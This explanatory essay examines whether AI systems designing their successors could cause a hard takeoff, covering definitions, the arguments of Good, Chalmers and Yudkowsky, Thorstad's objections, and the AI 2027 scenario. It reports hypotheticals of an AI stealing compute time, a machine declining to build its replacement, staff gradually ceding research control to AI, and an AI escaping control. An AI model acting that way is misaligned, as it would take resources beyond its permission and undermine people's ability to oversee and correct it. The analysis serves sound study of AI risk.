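# Hard takeoff: could AI systems that design their successors pass beyond the human range within weeks or months?

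## What is a hard takeoff, and how does it differ from fast progress?

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical scenario in which AI rises from roughly human level to far beyond it within weeks or months, because AI systems have taken over designing their successors. In a soft takeoff the same rise takes years or decades, which gives people time to respond. Both lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The statistician I. J. Good sketched the underlying idea in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". That name now covers any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, so it is broader than "hard takeoff", which is also known in the field as "FOOM".

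A hard takeoff differs from merely fast AI progress in three ways: AI's own design work is the main cause, each generation of systems arrives sooner than the one before, and AI capability passes beyond the human range within weeks or months. The human range covers the levels of ability at which people can do the work themselves, or at least check and follow it.

The requirement about cause is stricter than it may look, since almost any useful tool helps its makers a little. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of Google making web search 10 percent faster. If Google's own staff spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their working hours searching the web, the company saves 0.05 percent of its work time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is far too weak to matter.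 Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement.

Recursive self-improvement is the general name for such loops, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build better AI again. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), to cover everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where they do none. In that sense it has already begun, because AI has helped find better training methods and write the code of new AI systems. A hard takeoff would be one possible outcome.

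The second feature is generation time, a term Ord borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It is the time one cycle of the loop takes, from one AI system to the improved system that takes over its research. It differs from doubling time, which is how long a measure of capability takes to double. A company that quadruples capability once a year has the same doubling time as one that doubles it every six months, but its generation time is twice as long.

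### How companies build a model

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers ("weights") that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network processes trillions of words of text and code, predicting each fragment from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a computer adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made those predictions more accurate. Pretraining the largest models takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it only continues whatever text it receives.

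Post-training makes the network useful. Developers train it on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. They also give it problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose solutions a program can check, and reinforce whatever led to a correct solution. Ord notes that much of the recent progress in AI has relied on these problems.

The finished model also needs chips to produce each answer. Developers can get better results at this stage by letting the model work longer or by running many copies at once. They usually wrap the model in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives it tools and files and lets it carry out long tasks step by step.

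AI can help at all of these points. Ord's examples include AI that makes pretraining quicker or more productive, adjusts its own weights, rewrites its scaffold or, further back in the supply chain, designs chips. "Designing a successor" therefore covers more than older writing on the subject suggests. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described recursive self-improvement as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms. But with today's methods, the successor may well be a separate network from a new training run.

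Throughout this process, AI systems improve mainly through increases in compute and algorithmic progress. Compute is the computing power that companies use to train AI systems, run them and conduct research experiments. Algorithmic progress is the discovery of methods that reach the same capability with less compute. If a given level of performance took 100 units of compute last year and takes 25 this year, algorithms have become four times as efficient. A company that has also quadrupled its chips can train as though it had sixteen times last year's compute.

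The difference between hardware and software matters for a takeoff measured in months, because new chips need factories, electricity and construction crews, while a company can apply a better algorithm across its existing chips as soon as it starts the next run. Much of the debate therefore concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code alone while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

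### Four ways capability could climb

Suppose an AI capability score is 1 today and doubles every year while people do the research. Suppose too that 16 is roughly human level and that nobody can follow the work of a system at 1,024. These figures are invented, but we can use them to distinguish four cases.

Under steady exponential progress the score simply goes on doubling every year. It reaches 16 in year four and 1,024 in year ten.

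In a one-off tenfold speed-up, AI makes research ten times as fast, and the multiple stays at ten. If A(t) is the capability that people alone would reach after t years, Ord writes the sped-up version as A(10t). Each calendar year then delivers a decade of human-only progress. The doubling time falls from twelve months to about five weeks and remains there. Growth is still exponential, just as linear growth would have stayed linear with a steeper slope.

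In a single jump, by contrast, somebody discovers a method in month 18 that multiplies the score by 32, which equals five years of ordinary progress. The discovery doesn't help anyone find the next one, so the score goes back to doubling once a year.

In the final example, the loop keeps accelerating, because each generation doubles the score and takes two thirds as long as the one before. The first takes twelve months, the second eight, the third a little over five, and the tenth nine or ten days. After that, each generation in the example takes one week, since the time could hardly shrink to nothing in a real process.

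| Case | Score after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time from 16 to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential progress | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 years |
| One-off tenfold speed-up | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1 billion | about 7 months |
| Single jump, no feedback | 2 | 128 | 256 | 3.5 years |
| Accelerating loop | 2 | 4 | about 4,100 | about 6.5 months |

Only the accelerating loop is a hard takeoff. The single jump takes the score past human level overnight, but AI's design work may have played no part in it, and progress afterwards is as slow as before. The tenfold speed-up comes much closer. AI causes it, and the score crosses the human range in about seven months, so it counts as an intelligence explosion. It is not a hard takeoff because progress stays at the same pace from month one to month thirty instead of accelerating.

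Feedback alone does not produce that acceleration. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* illustrates feedback with bonds. If an investor holds a fixed sum in bonds, the returns add up linearly, but if the investor reinvests the returns, they compound. At a fixed interest rate, compounding produces only the steady exponential growth in the table's top row. The accelerating loop is like a bond that pays out at shorter and shorter intervals.

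The term "hard takeoff" applies only to the loop because an observer can't foresee its later pace from its early pace. The tenfold speed-up ends the third year some 260,000 times higher, though the loop, by then doubling every week, would overtake it about five months later if nothing stopped either. With a constant multiple, anyone who measures the pace in the first months also knows the pace in the last. The loop's score after two years is 4, the same as under steady progress, but the following twelve months multiply it by a thousand. Only the generation times, twelve months and then eight, reveal the coming acceleration. Ord suggests that requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times may be good policy.

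The speed-up can be just as dangerous. Ord stresses that A(10t) would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion even though the shape of the curve would not change, because legislatures, courts and safety testers would still work at their usual pace. In the two years it might take to draft and pass a regulation, AI would make as much progress as it used to make in twenty. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that institutions in general were designed for far longer timescales and would have no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

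Gaps between competitors would widen too. On the invented scale, a company three months behind the leader trails by a factor of 1.2 when the score doubles yearly, and by a factor of 5.7 after the speed-up. Ord expects these wider gaps to make a winner-take-all contest more likely. He also expects larger jumps from one release to the next, so society would lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

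All four rows depend on how one measures capability, and general intelligence has no agreed scale. Chess programs, for example, have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so, as Ord points out, the same record shows exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Generation time is less affected by the choice of scale because it is based on dates, though someone still has to decide what counts as a new generation.

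### Rival definitions

Other writers define takeoff differently, so the same events can count as fast under one definition and slow under another. Bostrom measures the time from when a machine reaches roughly human level to when its intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. He calls a takeoff fast if this takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. AI Impacts, a research group, considers these durations consistent with common usage but finds the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred generally ambiguous.

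Sources define these terms differently. Bostrom would class a rise that takes six months as moderate. The same rise is a hard takeoff under the reference entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate took place, because that entry covers "minutes, days, or months". It is a slow takeoff under CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, which defines slow as "months or years" and fast as days or hours.

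A definition based on duration also needs a starting point, and "human level" is a poor one if AI passes people in some fields long before others. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of competing definitions, describes a proposal by Tobias Baumann that avoids this problem by measuring how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of the world's economic activity grows.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also defines takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling happens first. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent times, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would bring the fastest economic growth in history. His definition measures how much warning people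 would get from the economy before growth becomes extreme. It doesn't specify how long any particular machine takes to become superintelligent.

This measure is weak because output can lag behind technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an AI sector that grows quickly, but from such a tiny base that it barely registers in world output until just before it dominates. A gradual technical development would then look like an abrupt economic one. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about the same measure in a written exchange. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until a superintelligent system ended human history within moments, in which case world output would give no warning.

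According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Yudkowsky himself thought of a hard takeoff as a single intelligence quickly becoming too competent for the world to control. This definition, which measures power relative to the rest of the world, captures what most people fear about a takeoff better than the other two do, but it is hard to apply in advance because nobody knows how capable a system would have to be before others could no longer stop it.

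### Speed, suddenness and concentration

Much of the confusion comes from using "takeoff" for three things that can vary separately: how long the rise in AI capability takes, how sharply it breaks with past trends, and whether one project gets far ahead of all the others.

Progress can be fast without being sudden. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the points a millimeter away. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes, without a sudden jump, from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

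The researcher Katja Grace has proposed measuring the suddenness of a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. By her measure, the 32-fold jump in the example above is a five-year discontinuity, however slow progress is in the years around it. CeSIA cites nuclear weapons as a historical example of a discontinuous leap, in this case in explosive power, and adds that such breaks have been rare in the history of technology.

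Takeoff scenarios also differ in how concentrated the progress is. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length on these matters, has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months, so his reputation for believing in a slow takeoff is misleading. But he rejects the idea that one project, or a handful, would outstrip everybody else, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario is fast, sudden and concentrated in one place.

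CeSIA's chapter suggests that a fast takeoff is more likely to leave a single project in front, because rivals have less time to catch up. This causal claim seems plausible but needs its own evidence. Rivals who run similar loops and copy each other's methods might stay close even if progress is very fast. A hard takeoff in the sense of the three features is fast by definition, but it can still be smooth throughout and can happen in one company or several.

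Yudkowsky's definition by control also doesn't specify what causes a hard takeoff. He came to put less weight on recursive self-improvement than his early writing might suggest. In *Hard Takeoff* he called it the biggest factor but "nowhere near" the only one. For example, an AI might take over or rent thousands of times more computers than it started with.

Yudkowsky went further after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo Zero, a program that became superhuman at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than them, because human engineers had found a better and simpler design. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". AISafety.info, an introductory reference site, reports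 that he now thinks ordinary improvements by human researchers may produce big leaps before any recursive self-improvement happens.

Go is limited evidence for this. As Yudkowsky concedes, it is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice. The program can also score its games without help, which is not possible in most intellectual work. But his broader point holds. AI could leave the human range within months because people found a better design or bought far more compute, and the world would have as little time to react as if AI systems had designed their own successors. That would fit his definition of a hard takeoff, but it would not show that AI systems can speed up their own development.

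Recursive self-improvement can also run for years without a hard takeoff. Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely", according to AISafety.info, and still predicts a slow takeoff.

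## How does the argument from machines that design their successors run?

The standard argument for an intelligence explosion appears in one paragraph of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

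The paragraph gives no timescale, and its reasoning would hold just as well if each machine took thirty years to produce a slightly better one. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good did predict an "explosive" development, meaning one far faster than any science had ever seen, with medicine and other fields making "giant strides every month". But he gave no reason for the monthly pace, and he was describing what the machines would do for science, not how fast they would replace one another.

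The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge added a claim about speed to the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He saw no reason why machines of greater than human intelligence would not create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He supported this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live or die, whereas people can test many solutions in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would, he argued, bring a comparable change. The analogy makes a single large speed-up plausible, but it doesn't show that each generation of machines would take less time than the last to create its successor, which distinguishes a hard takeoff from a constant speed-up.

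### The premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in three steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, that it will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that this will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each step with the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban.

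For a hard takeoff, the argument needs six premises:

1. AI reaches the level of the people who design AI.
2. Designing AI is among the things it then learns to do better than they do.
3. A better design is also a better designer.
4. The gain per generation does not shrink too fast.
5. Each generation takes less time than the one before.
6. Nothing outside the loop stops it before capability passes beyond the human range.

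Premise 1 sets a higher bar than Chalmers does, since an average person can't design AI systems. He offers two main arguments that machines can reach human level at all. If the brain is a machine, engineers should eventually be able to simulate it. If evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do the same faster.

Chalmers's argument for the move past human level relies on an "extendible method", one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, because whoever trained a human-level system could improve the learning algorithm or extend the training, and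 would probably soon have a more intelligent system.

Premise 3 avoids the objection that "intelligence" may not be one measurable thing. Chalmers shows that the argument needs only some ability that systems can use to build successors with even more of it. Programming ability might be one. Chalmers regards it as unsettled how strongly other abilities would rise along with it. AI could become vastly better at programming while improving much less at science, persuasion or warfare.

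He thinks the most likely outside obstacles are motives. People may decide not to build such systems, or advanced AI may conclude that creating a successor is not in its own interest. Good raised the second possibility in 1962, noting that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

### From "eventually" to "within weeks"

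Without premise 5, the other premises support only the conclusion that AI will eventually be far better than people. Some arithmetic shows how much the argument for a hard takeoff depends on the premises about gains and times.

If each generation is 10 percent more capable than its designer, capability rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers gives an example of how the argument might fail, in which the gains halve each time. If they are 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, every machine still designs a better one, but capability never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point. The argument can also fail if the gains shrink more slowly. If the nth gain is 10 percent divided by n (10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent and so on), capability has no upper limit, but a hundredfold rise takes about 60 billion billion generations.

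Chalmers gives special weight to the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportional increases in skill at designing intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis, and adds that it only needs to hold within one family of designs, for perhaps a hundred generations.

The time per generation then decides between a slow rise and a fast one:

| Gain per generation | Time per generation | Time to a hundredfold rise |
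|---|---|---|
| 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on | Any | Never |
| 10 percent throughout | One year throughout | 49 years |
| 10 percent throughout | One year, then each 10 percent shorter | Just under 10 years |
| 10 percent throughout | One month, then each 10 percent shorter | Just under 10 months |

Only the bottom row could be a hard takeoff. In the row above it, each generation arrives sooner than the last, as premise 5 requires, but the rise still takes a decade. So the premise is too weak by itself. For a hard takeoff, the generations must also be short from the start, shrink steeply, or bring gains much larger than 10 percent.

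Chalmers makes a weaker claim. He stipulates that each step past human level comes within decades of the one before, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. Even this pace requires a separate premise, that superhuman AI will run on hardware much faster than the brain. His most dramatic illustration builds on a model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in which each generation takes half as long as the last. In that illustration, speed and intelligence both grow beyond any limit in four years.

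### Yudkowsky's case for speed

Yudkowsky made the most sustained attempt to supply the missing reasons. In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he argued that a process good at improving other processes, when applied to itself, should either flatline or improve explosively ("FOOM"). Steady progress at a human pace would require the returns on self-improvement to fall within a narrow band, which he thought extremely unlikely. In *Hard Takeoff*, published the next day, he predicted that the trend would break once AI could do AI theory as human researchers do.

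Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the question as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI's intellectual work can go into building larger, faster or better-designed AI, which does more intellectual work. Whether this leads to a hard takeoff depends on how much additional intellectual work each unit of reinvestment yields.

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in a pile of uranium in Chicago in 1942. The average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms is called k. The reaction dies down if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and without these the reaction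 would have died down. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, because each generation would have been shorter.

Yudkowsky says he doesn't intend the uranium example as an argument by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. But the example shows the difference between two claims that the word "explosion" combines. In his terms, a hard takeoff requires returns that are well above break-even and that come back promptly.

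He thinks they would come back quickly because an AI could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on other people's computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. This reasoning fits today's systems less well than the self-rewriting AI he had in mind. A better scaffold can be used immediately, but a new model usually requires a training run first.

Yudkowsky expects high returns mainly because people have never been able to use their progress to improve the mind itself. Agriculture, science and computers all made later discoveries easier, and the gains compounded, but nobody could enlarge the human brain, speed up its neurons or improve its basic algorithms. All the growth in the historical record comes from much the same kind of mind using better tools. He argues that an AI that could improve both its mind and its tools should grow much faster.

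Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The brain gives off roughly a million times more heat per operation than physics requires, so he considers it physically possible to run thought a million times faster. Minds at that speed would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and would need about 21 hours for as many years of thinking as separate the birth of Socrates from the death of the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Whether they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips depends on how much of that time goes on thinking and how much on waiting for machines, materials and experiments. Yudkowsky limits the million-fold figure to thought that doesn't have to wait for the outside world.

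Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that the returns on improving intelligence don't fall sharply near human level. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The later step should have taken far longer than the earlier one if intelligence became drastically harder to improve as it rose. The human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. Good had reasoned similarly in 1962. Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms, so he expected the hard part to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Once engineers could build a machine equal to a baby, a "baby Newton" would cost only a small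 percentage more.

The evolution of human intelligence from an ape's level is some evidence that no barrier lies just above that level, but it is weak evidence about AI. Yudkowsky calls his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Selection for intelligence may have grown stronger along the way, which could have kept progress steady even as further gains became harder. Only a species whose ancestors made this step could ask the question, so the fact that ours did doesn't show that the step was likely. The step also took millions of years, which is short only by the standards of evolution.

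Yudkowsky also expects the smallest gains from using computing power to run more minds, larger gains from running bigger or faster ones, and the largest from running better-designed ones. He argues that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. Vinge similarly doubted that a dog's mind would ever arrive at a human insight, however fast it ran. If they are right, an estimate of takeoff speed that counts only copies of existing AI will be too low.

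A further argument is that the fastest AI design would determine the speed of takeoff. Some designs might need centuries to improve themselves to superintelligence, but people will keep trying new designs until they find a faster one. The takeoff that actually happens may therefore be very different from what a typical design would produce.

Yudkowsky writes that the climb to superintelligence might take "months or years, or days or seconds". His reasons, if sound, make a rapid climb more likely than the historical record would suggest, but they don't establish whether it would take a week or ten years.

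### Thorstad's objections, and some replies

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this part of the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the fullest philosophical critique of it. He grants that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that AI may approach the human level. He rejects the assumptions about growth: that gains do not diminish, that each generation takes less time than the last, and that no bottleneck or physical limit slows progress for long enough to matter.

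Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. The hypothesis he considers is that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through sustained growth that is exponential or faster. Even exponential growth is usually too slow, since a quantity that doubles every two years needs twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Similar curves have misled people before. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model had it reaching infinity by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad concludes that the hypothesis needs very strong evidence and that its defenders have offered only suggestive considerations.

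He is right about the burden, but he argues against a stronger claim than a hard takeoff requires. AI could pass beyond the human range within months even if its progress slowed soon afterwards. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on this debate, takes a similar middle position. It rates the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly bring changes that matter for safety.

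#### Ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the chip industry kept raising its research effort, and by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much effort as at the start. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the problems get harder regardless of who works on them. A small decline in productivity would also compound over many rounds of self-improvement.

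The best reply is that progress can accelerate even as ideas become steadily harder to find, if the improved machines do the extra research. An eighteenfold increase in effort over 43 years works out at about 14 percent more for each two-year doubling. Chipmakers had to hire people to supply that extra effort, but in a closed loop it would come from the machines. If a doubling of capability also doubled the research they could do, the available effort would rise by 100 percent each time while the required effort rose by 14 percent, and each doubling would arrive sooner than the last. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity.

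The reply's assumptions may be wrong. Twice the capability may not mean twice the useful research, and the figure for chips may be a poor guide to algorithms. But premise 4 still depends on the relative size of two rates, which people can try to measure, and a general tendency towards diminishing returns can't settle it.

Yudkowsky would add that all the historical figures come from research by people whose brains weren't changing. He borrows a principle from the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that an observed relationship, such as that between inflation and unemployment, can break down once the policy behind it changes. Replacing the researchers would be a change of that kind. This is a good reason to distrust projections from the historical figures, whether they suggest a fast takeoff or a slow one, but it doesn't provide a better projection.

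#### Does more computing power mean more intelligence?

Thorstad next argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

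At least for the games, this result depends on the scale, because chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Thorstad invites defenders to supply other measures that show exponential improvement, and the odds of beating a fixed opponent are one such measure. It is less clear that weather forecasts have a similar one. Chalmers conceded in 2010 that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. "Proportionate" gains therefore mean little until someone specifies the scale.

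#### The evidence Chalmers and Bostrom give

Thorstad is most convincing on the evidence for sustained gains. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person, arguing that a relatively small difference in design ability led Turing to the computer and the average person to nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Turing also had more intelligent contemporaries who designed no computers, which suggests that greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. Chalmers's fallback is that the thesis only has to hold for a limited number of generations, which lowers the requirement but adds no evidence that AI meets it.

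Bostrom's argument has a similar problem. He sets the rate at which intelligence grows equal to the design effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", his term for how strongly the system resists improvement. If effort rises in step with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. His curve that reaches infinity in 18 months requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. To get that fall, he supposes that capability doubles every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's law and software progress. But effort in the chip industry was not constant, and transistor counts don't measure intelligence. Thorstad argues that, with these corrections, the history of chips points to rising recalcitrance.

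#### Bottlenecks and physical limits

His remaining objections concern time and outside constraints. A process can't run faster than its slowest essential part allows. If nine tenths of the work in an algorithm speeds up without limit and the last tenth doesn't, the algorithm runs at most ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, which are unlikely to all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Transistors are also approaching the size of atoms, which limits how much smaller they can get.

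Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits on intelligence but sees little reason to think that humans are near them, since evolution would have had to stop, by coincidence, almost exactly at the ceiling. This answers the claim that AI can't get far beyond people, but it doesn't show that AI could do so quickly, which is what matters for premise 5.

Thorstad's own example of a bottleneck still allows very fast progress. A constant tenfold speed-up isn't a hard takeoff, but on the invented scale used earlier it would take AI across the human range in about seven months.

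## What would happen during a hard takeoff?

If the disputed premises held, a hard takeoff would probably begin inside one AI company. Its researchers would notice first, because AI would take over their work, starting with writing code, then running experiments, and finally choosing what to research.

### Inside the company

Coding is the first stage to be automated because tests give quick, pass-or-fail feedback. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

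In the experimental stage, a researcher gives an AI system a rough idea. The system designs a test, trains a small model, studies the result and proposes a version to run at full scale. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) describes a small example. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had spent months cutting the training time of a simple chatbot to just over two hours. He then gave the job to an AI agent, which cut the time by another 18 percent in a week. It did this with changes that Karpathy had missed, though none was particularly novel.

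AI systems would probably take over the choice of research directions last. Researchers call this skill "research taste", and it is hard to train because the results of a choice take a long time to appear and there are few examples to learn from.

People would have less to do at each stage. An engineer can read AI-written code before approving it. Once thousands of AI systems run experiments day and night, nobody can read everything, so staff approve plans and summaries instead. If AI then chooses research directions better than staff do, overruling it mostly slows the company down, so they are just told what the AI systems have decided. The company might hand over control without ever deciding to, because each step would look like a way to save time.

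Outsiders would see little of a hard takeoff. A company can use a new model for research immediately, but a public release requires safety tests and enough chips to serve customers. Anthropic's researchers were already using unreleased models by October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a company developed a new generation every month and kept each model to itself for three months, the public would always be three generations behind.

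### How large would the automated workforce be?

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run once AI reaches expert level. They divide the number of tokens the company's chips can generate in a day by the number that a day of research requires. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

OpenAI alone, they calculate, has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10¹³ (ten trillion) tokens a day. For the other number they use a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models generated an average of about 5 × 10⁵ (half a million) tokens in runs of up to eight hours. So:

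10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The AI systems could do the work of an estimated 20 million human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ today. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the number of tokens per researcher-day, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

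They also assume that expert-level systems would need no more compute per token than today's. If they needed a hundred times as much, the central estimate would fall to 200,000, which is still far more than any company's human staff. The calculation also counts all the chips that run OpenAI's models, though many of them serve paying customers. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in the Hindustan Times article that higher customer demand leaves less capacity for research in the short term.

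The workforce would then grow without new chips, because better software lets the same chips run more copies. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a hundredfold increase in copies would take between eight months and just over two years. Some of the fall in price, however, came from cheaper hardware. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

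But 20 million researchers would not make research thousands of times faster, because they would duplicate one another's work, wait for results they needed for the next step, and compete for chips to run experiments on.

### *AI 2027*, month by month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known attempt to put dates and speeds on this sequence. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. For each stage it gives a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain makes in one week the algorithmic progress that would take three weeks without AI, including the time spent waiting for experiments.

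| Date in the scenario | State of AI research | Multiplier | Role of OpenBrain's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 | Give it small, well-defined tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 almost matches the best research engineers | 3 | Each researcher manages a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any person | 4 | Manage the copies and supply research taste |
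| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 work like a company within the company | 10 | Most can no longer contribute usefully |
| August 2027 | AI passes the best people at all AI research tasks | 25 | Try to keep up with the results |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 takes over the research | 50 | Can barely follow |

In November the AI is vastly better at AI research than any person, and in December it is superintelligent. All these figures are forecasts made in 2025. If each multiplier held until the next one, OpenBrain would make more than nine years' worth of algorithmic progress in the first nine months of 2027, including about six years' worth in August and September.

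The multipliers are low for such a large workforce. In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people, which is close to Chan and colleagues' central estimate, but progress is only 50 times faster, mainly because experiments need chips. The multipliers also leave out growth in compute, which normally accounts for about half of AI progress, so in June, when algorithms improve ten times as fast, AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast. At that point, research would still slow by half without people.

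Governments react late and mostly to one another. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The United States responds with cyberattacks, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. Britain has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean public release, so British officials know nothing about the models it uses internally. In July, OpenBrain's American competitors call for immediate regulation, but too late to slow OpenBrain down. The same month, OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public.

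By August the White House has plans to seize other companies' data centers for OpenBrain and to attack Chinese ones. It also has an emergency shutdown system in case an AI escapes control. China wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. The story later splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down.

Any scenario this specific will be wrong in many details. *AI 2027* itself says that the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible outcomes would be slower. A note added later says that 2027 had been the authors' most likely single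 year, while their median dates were later.

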